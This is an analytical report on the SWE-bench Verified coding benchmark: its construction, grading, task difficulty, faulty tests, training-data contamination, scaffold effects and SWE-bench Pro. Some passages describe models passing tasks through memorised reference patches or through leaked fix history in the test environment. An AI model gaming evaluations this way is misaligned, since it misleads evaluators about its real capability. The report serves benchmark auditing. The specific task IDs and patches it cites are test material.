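# What SWE-bench Verified tests, and what its scores can support in a forecast

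## How SWE-bench Verified is built and scored

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark for AI coding ability. Its 500 tasks all come from open-source Python projects. In each task, an AI system gets a project's code and a description of a problem, and has to edit the code to fix it. Automatic tests then decide whether the edit worked. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, together with the academics who had built its larger predecessor, SWE-bench.

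A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified means that a model solved 400 of the 500 tasks. To use that score in a forecast, a forecaster needs to know what the tasks are like, what a model that solves 80% of them can do, and what a rising score predicts. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found that the tasks are mostly small bug fixes in a few well-known projects. This is largely because of how the builders collected the tasks and how they grade them.

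A software project keeps its code in a repository, which also records every past change. Someone who finds a bug or wants a new feature writes an issue. Someone who has a fix submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the repository. The edits themselves, written as lines to remove and lines to add, are called a patch.

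### One task from bug report to verdict

The task `django__django-11099` comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Its name ends with the number of the pull request the task was built from, according to the naming scheme in the SWE-bench documentation.

In the bug report *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Robert Grosse reported that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. Django checked each username against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which was meant to allow only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text. Grosse proposed using `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z` instead and described the change as trivial.

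A contributor took on the fix, confirmed during review that `^` and `\A` behave the same in this code, and put the `^` back. The merged fix therefore only replaces `$` with `\Z` in two lines, one for ASCII names and one for names in other scripts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces it in full. This accepted human fix is the task's gold patch.

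The pull request also changed Django's tests, which are short programs that run a piece of the code and fail if the result is wrong. The archive of Debian, a Linux distribution, has an older and a later copy of the test file, *test_validators.py*. The older copy lists usernames that Django must refuse, such as `o'connell`, but none that end with a line break. The later copy adds `trailingnewline`, followed by a line break, to the bad names in each of the two username tests.

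An AI system attempting the task sees the repository as it stood before the fix, plus the issue's title and text. It doesn't see the gold patch, the new tests or the pull request discussion. In this case the issue names the right file and proposes a workable pattern, so little searching remains. Other issues are less helpful, and the codebases are large. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of about 6,400 files and 407,000 lines of code across the Django tasks in the original benchmark.

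The system writes a patch, and from there a script does the grading. The script restores the repository to its state before the fix, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the system's patch and runs the tests. It checks two groups of them:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is in. They check that the problem is gone. In the Django task these are the two username tests, because the old pattern lets the new bad name through.
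- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both before and after the gold patch. They check that the new code hasn't broken anything, and they come from the same test files. Django's file, for example, also checks that the software refuses `godzilla` as too common a password and `42424242` as entirely numeric.

A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes. A patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old test gets zero, as does a patch that won't apply even after the script tries to repair its formatting. In the original benchmark, the median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so often only one test checks whether the bug is fixed.

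This procedure doesn't compare the system's code with the gold patch, so a system can solve the problem differently as long as its patch passes the tests. For example, a system might edit the same two lines of Django but use both `\A` and `\Z`, as Grosse had suggested. If the contributor was right about `^` and `\A`, that pattern accepts and rejects the same names as the merged one, and the patch should pass. Tests sometimes reject correct solutions, and this was the main reason for the review that gave SWE-bench Verified its name.

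### Selecting the 500 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, wanted tasks that were too hard for the models of 2023 but easy to check automatically. They began with the most downloaded Python packages and collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 repositories on GitHub, a website where projects host their code. They kept the roughly 11,400 that had been merged by the maintainers, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files.

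They then ran the tests before and after each fix, and dropped every candidate that wouldn't install or had no test that went from failing to passing. They also tried to exclude tasks whose tests call a function that first appears in the fix, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. That left 2,294 tasks, about one in forty of the original pull requests.

The filters are hard to avoid, because the model needs an issue to work from and its solution is graded with the new tests. But they also affect which kinds of tasks remain. Brand and Denain note that a merged change that comes with its own tests tends to be a small, isolated bug fix.

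By August 2024 the best systems solved 20% of the original set, and OpenAI had found that some of the remaining tasks were close to impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. In the issue, a user reports that the `copy` option has no effect and asks whether they have missed something. The hidden test requires the code to raise a deprecation warning in the exact words the developers chose while discussing the pull request. A system given only the issue would be very unlikely to produce that wording.

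OpenAI therefore had 93 developers with Python experience examine a random sample of 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks. Each developer first had to pass a trial on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers independently marked each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague to be a fair test, and on whether the fail-to-pass tests rejected valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question or flagged another major fault.

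One reviewer's objection was enough to remove a task, and 68.3% of the sampled tasks were removed. Reviewers flagged unfair tests in 61.1% of tasks and vague issue descriptions in 38.3%. OpenAI says the rule probably removed some sound tasks too, which it accepted in order to be more confident in the rest.

The reviewers also estimated how long a developer would need to decide on a fix and write it, in one of four brackets:

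- less than 15 minutes
- 15 minutes to 1 hour
- 1 to 4 hours
- more than 4 hours

Reviewers estimated how long the tasks would take from reading them, and OpenAI didn't time anyone doing the work. The reviewers weren't necessarily experts in the project, and their estimates assume an engineer who finds the solution. OpenAI expects that a typical engineer would fail some of the tasks.

Roughly 540 tasks passed the review. To cut these to 500, OpenAI kept as many as it could from the two longest time brackets, which had few tasks left, and filled the remaining places at random from the shorter ones. This step therefore slightly favoured long tasks.

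Changing the set of tasks alone had a large effect on scores. With the same supporting software, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the Verified set. Part of the gain could come from an easier mix, because the Verified set has a smaller share of tasks that take more than an hour. OpenAI responds that scores also rose within the time brackets, as expected if the review had removed impossible tasks at every level of difficulty. That explanation seems right for the two shortest brackets, where the effect is clearest, but the longer ones have too few tasks to support a firm conclusion.

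### From 500 verdicts to a headline score

The headline score is the percentage of tasks solved. Every task counts for 0.2 percentage points, whether reviewers estimated it would take less than 15 minutes or more than four hours. A model can therefore gain ten points from quick fixes alone, and you can't tell this from the headline score.

The number of tasks also varies a little between evaluators. Epoch AI, which documents its runs in *SWE-bench Verified*, uses 484 because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 to evaluate GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that its exclusions make very little difference.

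The scaffold matters far more. A language model only produces text, and the scaffold is the software that gives it prompts and tools and lets it work in repeated steps. In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues used very little scaffolding. A search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model had to write its patch in a single response. Their best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the original SWE-bench set.

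Later scaffolds let the model work more like a programmer, opening files, running commands and trying again after an error. In Epoch AI's version, the model takes one action, sees the output and then takes the next. The model has a command line and two editing tools, and the prompt tells it not to change the tests. It has no network access, and Epoch AI deletes all project history later than the issue because that history contains the human fix.

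OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original tasks, was 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a much better one. A score therefore measures the model and the scaffold together. The SWE-bench team publishes one ranking that is open to any system and another in which every model runs in the same minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, with only a command line. A trend line drawn through scores from different scaffolds partly measures progress in scaffolds.

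### Why the score became a standard

OpenAI wrote in 2026 that the score had become a standard metric in the release of leading models. The benchmark suited this use because a script does the grading, real users reported the problems, and people had checked the tasks by hand. GPT-4o scored 33.2% when the benchmark was released, which also left plenty of room for later models to improve.

OpenAI used SWE-bench under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking and forecasting dangerous capabilities in its models. The benchmark was one of several evaluations OpenAI used to judge whether a model had reached the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy, the ability to act without human help. Impossible tasks worried the company because a benchmark that marks correct work as wrong makes a model look less capable, and so less risky, than it is. OpenAI warned at the time that the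 tasks covered only a narrow part of autonomy, and that models' training data probably included some of them.

In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI then stopped reporting the benchmark, citing faulty tests and contamination (the presence of tasks or answers in a model's training data). Scores kept rising. An archived leaderboard from the testing company Vals AI, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), shows Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on 1 September 2026 and six other models between 95.0% and 96.4%, with all seven run on mini-SWE-agent.

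This is saturation, meaning that scores are so near the maximum that they no longer distinguish models. First and seventh place are only ten tasks apart. The ranking is now of little use to a forecaster, but the level of the scores is still informative. Brand and Denain wrote in 2025 that saturation would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python repositories on their own.

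## What tasks the benchmark contains and how hard they are

Brand and Denain limited their conclusion about saturation to small and medium issues because the benchmark has very few large ones, as shown by the time estimates OpenAI collected from its reviewers.

OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asked reviewers to estimate how long a fix would take an experienced engineer, not counting the few hours the engineer had already spent getting to know the codebase. The example for a fix under 15 minutes was adding some assertions to a function. The examples for the 1-to-4-hour bracket were substantially rewriting a function or editing several files. The example for the longest bracket was an esoteric problem that needs a lot of research and more than 100 changed lines.

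OpenAI counts 196 tasks in the shortest bracket and 45 in the two longest together. Brand and Denain found that just three of those 45 exceed four hours, and they also measured how much code the gold patches change:

| Estimated time | Tasks | Share | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 15 minutes | 196 | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8% | 50 |
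| More than 4 hours | 3 | under 1% | not reported |

The reviewers' time estimates rise with the size of the fix, so they were probably right about which tasks are bigger. The times themselves are less certain, because METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, timed engineers on six of the tasks and found the estimates too low.

### Mostly small bug fixes

In *SWE-PolyBench*, a study from Amazon, Rashid, Bock and colleagues (2025) had a language model classify each Verified task from its issue and gold patch. The model labelled 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. The average gold patch changes 1.2 files and 1.87 functions.

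Brand and Denain illustrate this with an issue from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Someone who doesn't know the sympy code can understand the problem from the issue. The reviewers put the issue in the shortest bracket, and the accepted pull request changed five lines. The issue also includes a suggested fix, slightly different from the one the maintainers merged.

OpenAI's example of a sound task also comes from sympy. A user reports that a function called `kernS` crashes on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code uses a variable before giving it a value. The hidden test runs the function on the same text and checks the result. There is little to interpret, and the user has supplied a way to reproduce the crash.

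Much of the benchmark's bias towards bug fixes comes from its selection rules. Every task needs a fail-to-pass test, which fails before the code change and passes after it. Bug fixes usually come with one because they correct the software's behaviour. Pure refactoring usually doesn't, because the behaviour stays the same. New features are often excluded because their tests depend on names or messages that the issue doesn't mention.

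OpenAI's review narrowed the mix further. Rashid and colleagues found 75.5% bug fixes and 18.4% feature requests in the original SWE-bench, so the share of features fell by more than half. The effect on long tasks was even larger. OpenAI reports that 77.8% of the original tasks would take under an hour, so about 377 of the 1,699 tasks its reviewers examined would take longer. Only 45 of these remain, or about one in eight, even though the final selection favoured long tasks. More than one in three of the shorter tasks passed the review. Large changes leave more room for vague descriptions and for tests that reject a valid solution, so a review that removes tasks with these flaws will tend to remove large changes.

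Tasks collected this way also have small patches in other programming languages. Kabir Khandpur used the SWE-bench collection method to build SWE-bench Multilingual (2025), which has 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine languages and a median gold patch of 10 changed lines. Khandpur, too, attributes the small size to the collection method.

### Twelve projects, many old issues

Django supplies nearly half the tasks, and eleven other projects supply the rest. Django, sympy, the documentation generator Sphinx, the plotting library Matplotlib and scikit-learn together account for over 80% of the benchmark, while the five smallest contributors account for about 8%. A model's score therefore depends heavily on how well it handles Django, and weakness in one of the small projects barely affects it.

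Half the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and some were 12 years old when Brand and Denain examined them. One, reported in 2019, concerns a Django project moving from Python 2 to Python 3, a transition that was nearly over by then. The fixes Brand and Denain checked for such issues use Python features that still work. But the old code makes less use of practices that Python programmers have since adopted, such as type hints, which state what kind of data a function expects.

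Brand and Denain concluded that results on these projects may not carry over to private code that a model has never seen. The projects' age and fame also make contamination likely. Khandpur's results fit that concern. Using the same scaffold, SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 63% of SWE-bench Verified but only 43% of the multilingual tasks. The cause of the gap is unclear because the languages and projects both changed and nobody rated the difficulty of the new tasks. Still, a 20-point drop on tasks collected in the same way is a reason not to treat a Verified score as a general measure of bug-fixing ability.

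### What a score of 91% can mean

Reviewers expected the 455 tasks in the two shortest brackets (196 + 259) to take an hour or less. A model that solved all of these and none of the longer tasks would score 455/500, or 91%, ten points above the best score of February 2026.

Progress on long tasks adds little to the score. A model that went from solving none of the 45 long tasks to solving all of them would gain nine points. Solving the three that take more than four hours would add 0.6 points, less than many evaluators would treat as a real difference between two models.

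Reporting scores by bracket would fix much of this, and Anthropic has done it for part of the benchmark. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic states that the model solved 21 of the 45 long tasks, or 47%. The model's headline score was 80.9%, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. If both results describe the same level of performance, the model solved about 84% of the tasks under an hour. The headline score alone would be consistent with solving any number of the long tasks, from none to all 45.

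The bracket has only 45 tasks, so if they are treated as a sample of similar work, the 95% margin of error on Opus 4.5's result is about 15 points either way. Anthropic used the bracket to check whether models could do tasks that take an entry-level engineer two to eight hours, but reviewers estimated that 42 of the 45 would take an experienced engineer one to four hours. An entry-level engineer would be slower, which closes some of that gap, but the bracket is still a weak test of tasks near eight hours.

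Above 91%, the headline score sets a minimum on the number of long tasks a model has solved. Only 455 tasks are not long, so a model that solves N tasks must have solved at least N − 455 long ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, a result discussed on the forum LessWrong under *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, so it solved at least 14 long tasks. Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% by September, which means it solved 485 tasks, including at least 30 long ones, or two-thirds of the bracket.

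These scores are close to saturation, the point at which Brand and Denain expected human engineers to be able to concentrate on work the benchmark doesn't capture, such as designing systems, developing new features and creative problem solving. They also credited the benchmark for its realism, because a model has to use tools to find the right place in a large codebase, whereas most earlier coding benchmarks set self-contained puzzles like those in job interviews. The high scores and the realism together support a fairly strong conclusion about routine Python maintenance, provided the passing patches reflect coding skill. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", and the doubts are mostly about whether the patches do reflect that skill.

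### Measuring difficulty from the task itself

The time brackets are coarse, and more than half the tasks fall into the same one. Two studies from 2026 try to estimate difficulty more finely.

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) uses item response theory, a method from school testing. It gives each AI system an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, and sets the probability of success at `1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))`. A system has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and an 88% chance when its ability is two units higher. Ge and colleagues estimated abilities and difficulties from published results, then trained a second model to predict a task's difficulty from its issue, gold patch, tests and repository. This let them predict results on held-out tasks.

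They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. On SWE-bench Verified, predictions based only on each system's average success rate scored 0.718, and adding the task features raised this to 0.841. In a separate comparison, features from the issue text alone predicted success fairly well, with an AUC of 0.786, and adding features from the code and tests raised this to 0.845.

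In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) studied 45,769 tasks from other collections, all attempted by Qwen3-Coder-480B in one scaffold. The model always succeeded on about half the tasks and always failed on about a third. They used 54 measurements of each task to predict whether any attempt would succeed, with an AUC of 0.863. The strongest predictors were the number of lines the gold patch deletes, the number of separate places it edits and the distance between them. Success was also less likely in large repositories with many top-level folders.

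Measurements of the issue's wording alone reached only 0.599. This doesn't contradict Ge and colleagues, because the measurements covered things like pronouns and sentence structure, not whether the issue explains the problem well. Wording mattered more for tasks of middling difficulty. The result for repositories needs some caution. Al-Haque and Johnson split their data by task, so the same project could appear in both the training and the test data, and the predictor may partly have learned which projects the model handles well.

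If these patterns hold for other models, SWE-bench Verified is easy because its typical gold patch is short and stays in one file. Al-Haque and Johnson recommend reporting results by difficulty quartile, which would show whether a model has improved on hard tasks or only on easy ones. Both methods use the gold patch, so they work well for auditing a benchmark, but a developer can't use them to predict how hard a new bug will be.

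### Issues that suggest their own fix

The sympy issue that Brand and Denain chose includes a suggested fix, and so does Grosse's report about Django usernames. Researchers disagree about whether such tasks belong in the benchmark.

Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) call this a "solution leak" in *SWE-Bench+*. They compared the patches that GPT-4, running in the SWE-agent scaffold, had passed the tests with against the gold patches and the issue discussions. The issue or its comments clearly outlined the solution in 82 of 251 successes on the original benchmark, and in 37 of 112 (33%) on SWE-bench Verified. In one sympy issue, the user had posted the exact code change. Aleithan and colleagues argue that a model that copies such a fix hasn't shown it can solve the problem.

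Brand and Denain reject the term. They point out that open-source users often suggest fixes, and that many projects' bug report forms ask for one. In their view, a benchmark made of real bug reports should include suggested fixes, but readers should take them into account when interpreting a score.

The 33% figure is a share of one early system's successes. That system solved only 22% of the benchmark and would be expected to succeed most often where the issue already gave the fix, so the share among all 500 tasks could be much lower. The figure also counts fixes that appear only in the issue's comments, which can't help a system that receives just the issue's title and text.

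*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) takes a middle position. It says that keeping the suggested fixes may be valid if a system's future users will write equally explicit reports, but that the fixes change what the benchmark measures if the score is supposed to show how well a system works out a fix from an ordinary bug report. This seems right, and it means the dispute depends on what users actually write.

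### Requests as users write them

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) collected the opening requests from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and kept the 718 that were written by a user and asked for a definite piece of work. In 88% of these, the user stated the problem or the wanted feature and added little or nothing else. Only 7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, are that sparse. People usually give a coding agent much less information than these issues contain, though suggested fixes may well be normal in bug reports to maintainers, as Brand and Denain hold.

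To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 tasks from the two benchmarks, about half bug fixes and half feature requests. A language model sorted each issue's sentences by the kind of information they contained, such as the observed failure, the desired behaviour or the steps to reproduce it, and then rephrased them in a casual style. The researchers could then remove one kind of information at a time without changing the code, the gold patch or the tests.

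Seven models each ran three times on each version, all in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. Every model solved fewer tasks with realistic requests. The drop ranged from 4.0 to 8.0 percentage points and averaged 6.4. It was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for feature requests. The ranking also changed, with Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro moving from fourth place to second.

Most of the loss on bug fixes came from omitting the statement of what the software should do instead. In a closer test of four models, removing that statement lowered scores by 8.0 points on average. Removing the reproduction steps and the details of the user's computer made no measurable difference, and neither did the casual style. Scores fell less on feature requests, probably because these already include what the user wants.

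These numbers can't be used directly to correct SWE-bench Verified scores. Half the rewritten tasks are feature requests, compared with 9% in Verified, and the best of the seven models solved only 53.9% of the tasks in their original wording. Kim and colleagues tested none of the leading models of 2026, which may be better at inferring what a user wants. They also had to choose issues that contained every kind of information, so rewriting could remove more from these tasks than from most.

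The grading probably makes the drop look larger than it would be in practice. The hidden tests require the behaviour described in the original issue, even when the shortened request omits it. A system that makes a different but sensible choice fails, whereas a real user might accept the result or ask for a small change.

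## What moves the score besides coding skill

Hidden tests sometimes check for things that even the full original issue doesn't mention. A model then fails however well it codes, unless its solution happens to match what the maintainers did or it has memorized their fix from its training data. These faulty tests lower scores, and contamination can raise them again on the same tasks. The choice of scaffold can shift a score by as much as faulty tests or contamination can.

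### Tests that reject correct work

In 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks are invalid. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the SWE-bench leaderboard had solved. They reviewed 40 of these by hand for unclear issues and overly restrictive tests, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. At that rate, just under 30 of the 85 are invalid, or about 6% of the benchmark. Applying the same rate to tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved raised the total to 10%.

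Brand and Denain judged tasks strictly because they wanted an upper bound on the rate of invalid tasks. For example, they counted one task as invalid because its issue reports a failure only with negative hours, while the tests also check negative minutes. They thought a looser standard could bring the rate closer to 5%.

OpenAI's February 2026 audit found far more faults. It covered 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. In 59.4% of the tasks, OpenAI found flaws in the tests or description serious enough to make the task extremely difficult or impossible, even for the best model or a human.

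The audit's reviewers found flaws in 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. If they were right, 16% is a minimum, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks, and some of those may be flawed too.

The two estimates are based on similar numbers of hard tasks. Brand and Denain's 10% is 50 tasks, which at a fault rate of 35% implies a pool of about 140. The estimates therefore differ mostly because the reviewers found faults at different rates. OpenAI's figure is probably better, since its reviewers examined every task in the pool and Brand and Denain examined 40. Epoch AI's benchmark page still gives 5–10%, next to the "Flawed" label.

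OpenAI found that 49 of the audited tasks (35.5%) had tests so narrow that they enforce one particular way of writing the solution. In `pylint-dev__pylint-4551`, a user asks that pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, take type hints into account. The accepted fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by that name. The issue never mentions the name, so if a patch does the same job with a differently named function, the import fails and none of the tests in the file can run. This task passed both the original SWE-bench filters and OpenAI's 2024 review.

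Another 18.8%, or 26 tasks, had tests that check for behaviour the issue doesn't describe. For example, the pull request behind `sympy__sympy-18199` fixed three issues with `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p. The task description includes only one of them, that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI reports that models often fix the described problem but fail the tests for the other two. The remaining seven flawed tasks had miscellaneous problems.

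Tests can also be too lenient, which raises scores. Brand and Denain cite work by Wang and colleagues, who ran projects' full test suites instead of only the files used for grading and found that some passing patches had broken other parts of the code. OpenAI's audit was unlikely to catch overly lenient tests because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) seems to contradict OpenAI's result. As part of a larger study, project maintainers reviewed 31 AI-written patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one of those issues (3.7%).

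The samples are very different, though. METR didn't choose the 31 patches at random, as they came from a pilot and a later check. They also came from only three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest), whereas OpenAI's published examples of faulty tests are from pylint, sympy and Django. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task's tests would reject correct solutions, while METR's maintainers judged whether they would merge a particular patch. A patch that fails an unfair test can still be bad for other reasons. The maintainers were also strict, rejecting about a third of the human gold patches they were shown. METR's figure is therefore weak evidence against the 16%.

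### Answers in the training data

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One was `django__django-14725`, whose tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned such a parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and correctly predicted that hidden tests would check new behaviour. Django's release notes list the parameter under version 4.1.

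A model can know Django's release notes without having seen the benchmark, and a programmer who knew them would have the same advantage. But a model that passes a task this way is using information that isn't in the issue, and it wouldn't have that information for a new bug in private code.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about every task in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. Over 15 turns, GPT-5 could change its questions, the target model's general instructions and the opening words of the target's answer, based on what had worked so far. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the target had revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away too much itself, and OpenAI's staff then reviewed the published examples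 by hand.

The three targets were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI published one example from each:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only the ID of the Django username task, `django__django-11099`. It reproduced the gold patch exactly, including the line numbers, and gave a close paraphrase of the issue.
- **GPT-5.2** received a task ID and part of an issue title about Django's login code. It named the right file and method and recalled the new condition, `if username is None or password is None`.
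- **Claude Opus 4.5** received the ID and a short description of a task from Astropy, an astronomy library. It quoted the four lines that the fix had removed and the comment above them.

The Gemini example is the most convincing because the prompt contained only the ID. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact gold patch, but the model put the new condition too early. In the real fix, Django stops only after it has looked for the username under another field name. The lines that Opus reproduced were in Astropy's code before the fix, so the model could have learned them from an ordinary copy of the library.

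These examples show that all three models had seen material from some of the tasks, but not how many tasks are affected or how many points contamination adds. Brand and Denain also mention a small piece of evidence against a contamination effect. On SWE-bench Multimodal, a related benchmark with images, a model did better on issues from after its training cutoff, though the sample was small and the newer issues may have been easier.

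### How a model can score 93.9% with 82 flawed tasks

A model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best score when OpenAI published its audit was 80.9%, so the flawed tasks may partly explain why progress had slowed. Two months later, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model averaged 93.9% over five runs of all 500 tasks.

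At 93.9%, the model fails about 30 tasks in an average run. Even if every failure was on a flawed task, it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 flawed tasks. The same calculation for Claude Opus 5's 97.0% in the Vals AI results gives at least 67. The other six models at 95% or more, which come from several companies, must each have passed at least 57.

Memorisation is one possible explanation, and Anthropic tested for it. A Claude-based auditor compared each patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that the model had memorised the solution. It looked for signs such as distinctive comments or identical code where other approaches were possible, and was told to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A second, rule-based check looked for copied comments. Anthropic then removed every task with a flagged attempt by any of the models and recalculated the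 scores.

Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points under a filter strict enough to remove 8–15% of the tasks from each of three SWE-bench versions. The full lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points, so most of it remained. Anthropic concluded that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement, and cited similar gains on internal benchmarks that were in no training data.

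Anthropic found signs of memorisation. In one case, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the reference patch and finished with the patch's exact helper functions. When Anthropic added the flagged tasks back in, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks.

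The filter supports Anthropic's claim about the improvement between models better than it supports the 93.9% score. An auditor that looks for copied code could miss a model that has memorized only the name of a parameter and writes the rest of the code itself. On tasks with narrow tests, that name may be the only memorized detail the model needs to pass.

Some of the flawed tasks may also be easier than OpenAI thought. OpenAI acknowledges that some models might think of adding a function like `get_annotation`, and a stronger model may be better at predicting what a project's maintainers would do. That skill is useful in an existing codebase, but it isn't the same as fixing the problem described. The published results don't show how much each explanation contributes, so the last ten points or so of these scores are weak evidence of better bug fixing.

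### How much the scaffold changes

Brand and Denain concluded that the scaffold affects performance on the benchmark as much as the model does. The first three comparisons below are theirs, and the last two are from Vals AI's 2026 results:

| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% (standard) | 70.2% (custom) | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o | 23% (SWE-agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) | 10.2 |
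| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% (Epoch AI's tools) | 57.6% (Agentless) | 24.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.8% (Claude Code) | 88.6% (mini-SWE-agent) | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% (Codex) | 82.6% (mini-SWE-agent) | 6.2 |

DeepSeek reported the higher R1 score itself. Brand and Denain found that some models often couldn't call the tools in Epoch AI's scaffold, which made the run fail. A low score can therefore mean that a model wasn't trained to use a particular set of tools. Some scaffolds generate several patches and submit the most promising one, which costs more to run and makes the score less representative of what a user gets from a single attempt.

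A model's score depends partly on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it through each task. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. Epoch AI found that the scaffold affects scores more than any other choice in setting up a benchmark, and that weaker models are especially sensitive to it. The software interface used to reach a model can also matter, and OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer one.

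A more elaborate scaffold isn't always better. In the Vals AI results, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored lower in their developers' own coding products than in the minimal mini-SWE-agent. Both products also cost much less per task. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $0.67 and took about two minutes per task in Claude Code, compared with $1.92 and over nine minutes in mini-SWE-agent. Part of the gap in scores may therefore come from how long the model worked.

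Mistakes in the test environment can have an even larger effect. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. Its test environment mistakenly included the projects' later change history, where the model read the human fixes. This differs from contamination because the model found the answers during the test and needn't have seen them in training.

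A change of scaffold can affect a trend in scores, as Epoch AI's own series shows. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits (caps on how much text a model can read and write during a task), and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI reran key models under the new version, and its default graph now leaves out all earlier results.

METR notes that Epoch AI's earlier scores tended to be lower than those developers reported. A single trend line through Epoch AI's old and new results would show a jump in early 2026 that came partly from the upgrade. The models that Epoch AI ran under both versions are the best guide to how much the upgrade contributed.

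### SWE-bench Pro has similar problems

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which comes from the data company Scale AI. SWE-bench Pro's tasks need larger changes across several files. OpenAI had also found less contamination in it, and none of the models it probed could reproduce a complete gold patch.

In Scale AI's original paper, *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 had the highest score, at 23.3%. Within eight months, the top score on the 731 public tasks had reached 80.3%. Part of this rise may come from scaffolds. Scale AI ran every model in the same scaffold, while Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% in Anthropic's own, according to the score-comparison site Wombatech. In June 2026, the top score on Scale AI's standardised leaderboard was 59.1%, from GPT-5.4. Because the two scores come from different models, the 21-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the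 scaffold alone.

The day after OpenAI's recommendation, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude. The most common fault was lenient tests. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but every test supplies one. In another, the tests require a wrong answer because of a mistake that the project's developers corrected only later.

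OpenAI later published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the tasks and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4%). In the second, five engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that overall about 30% of the benchmark is broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

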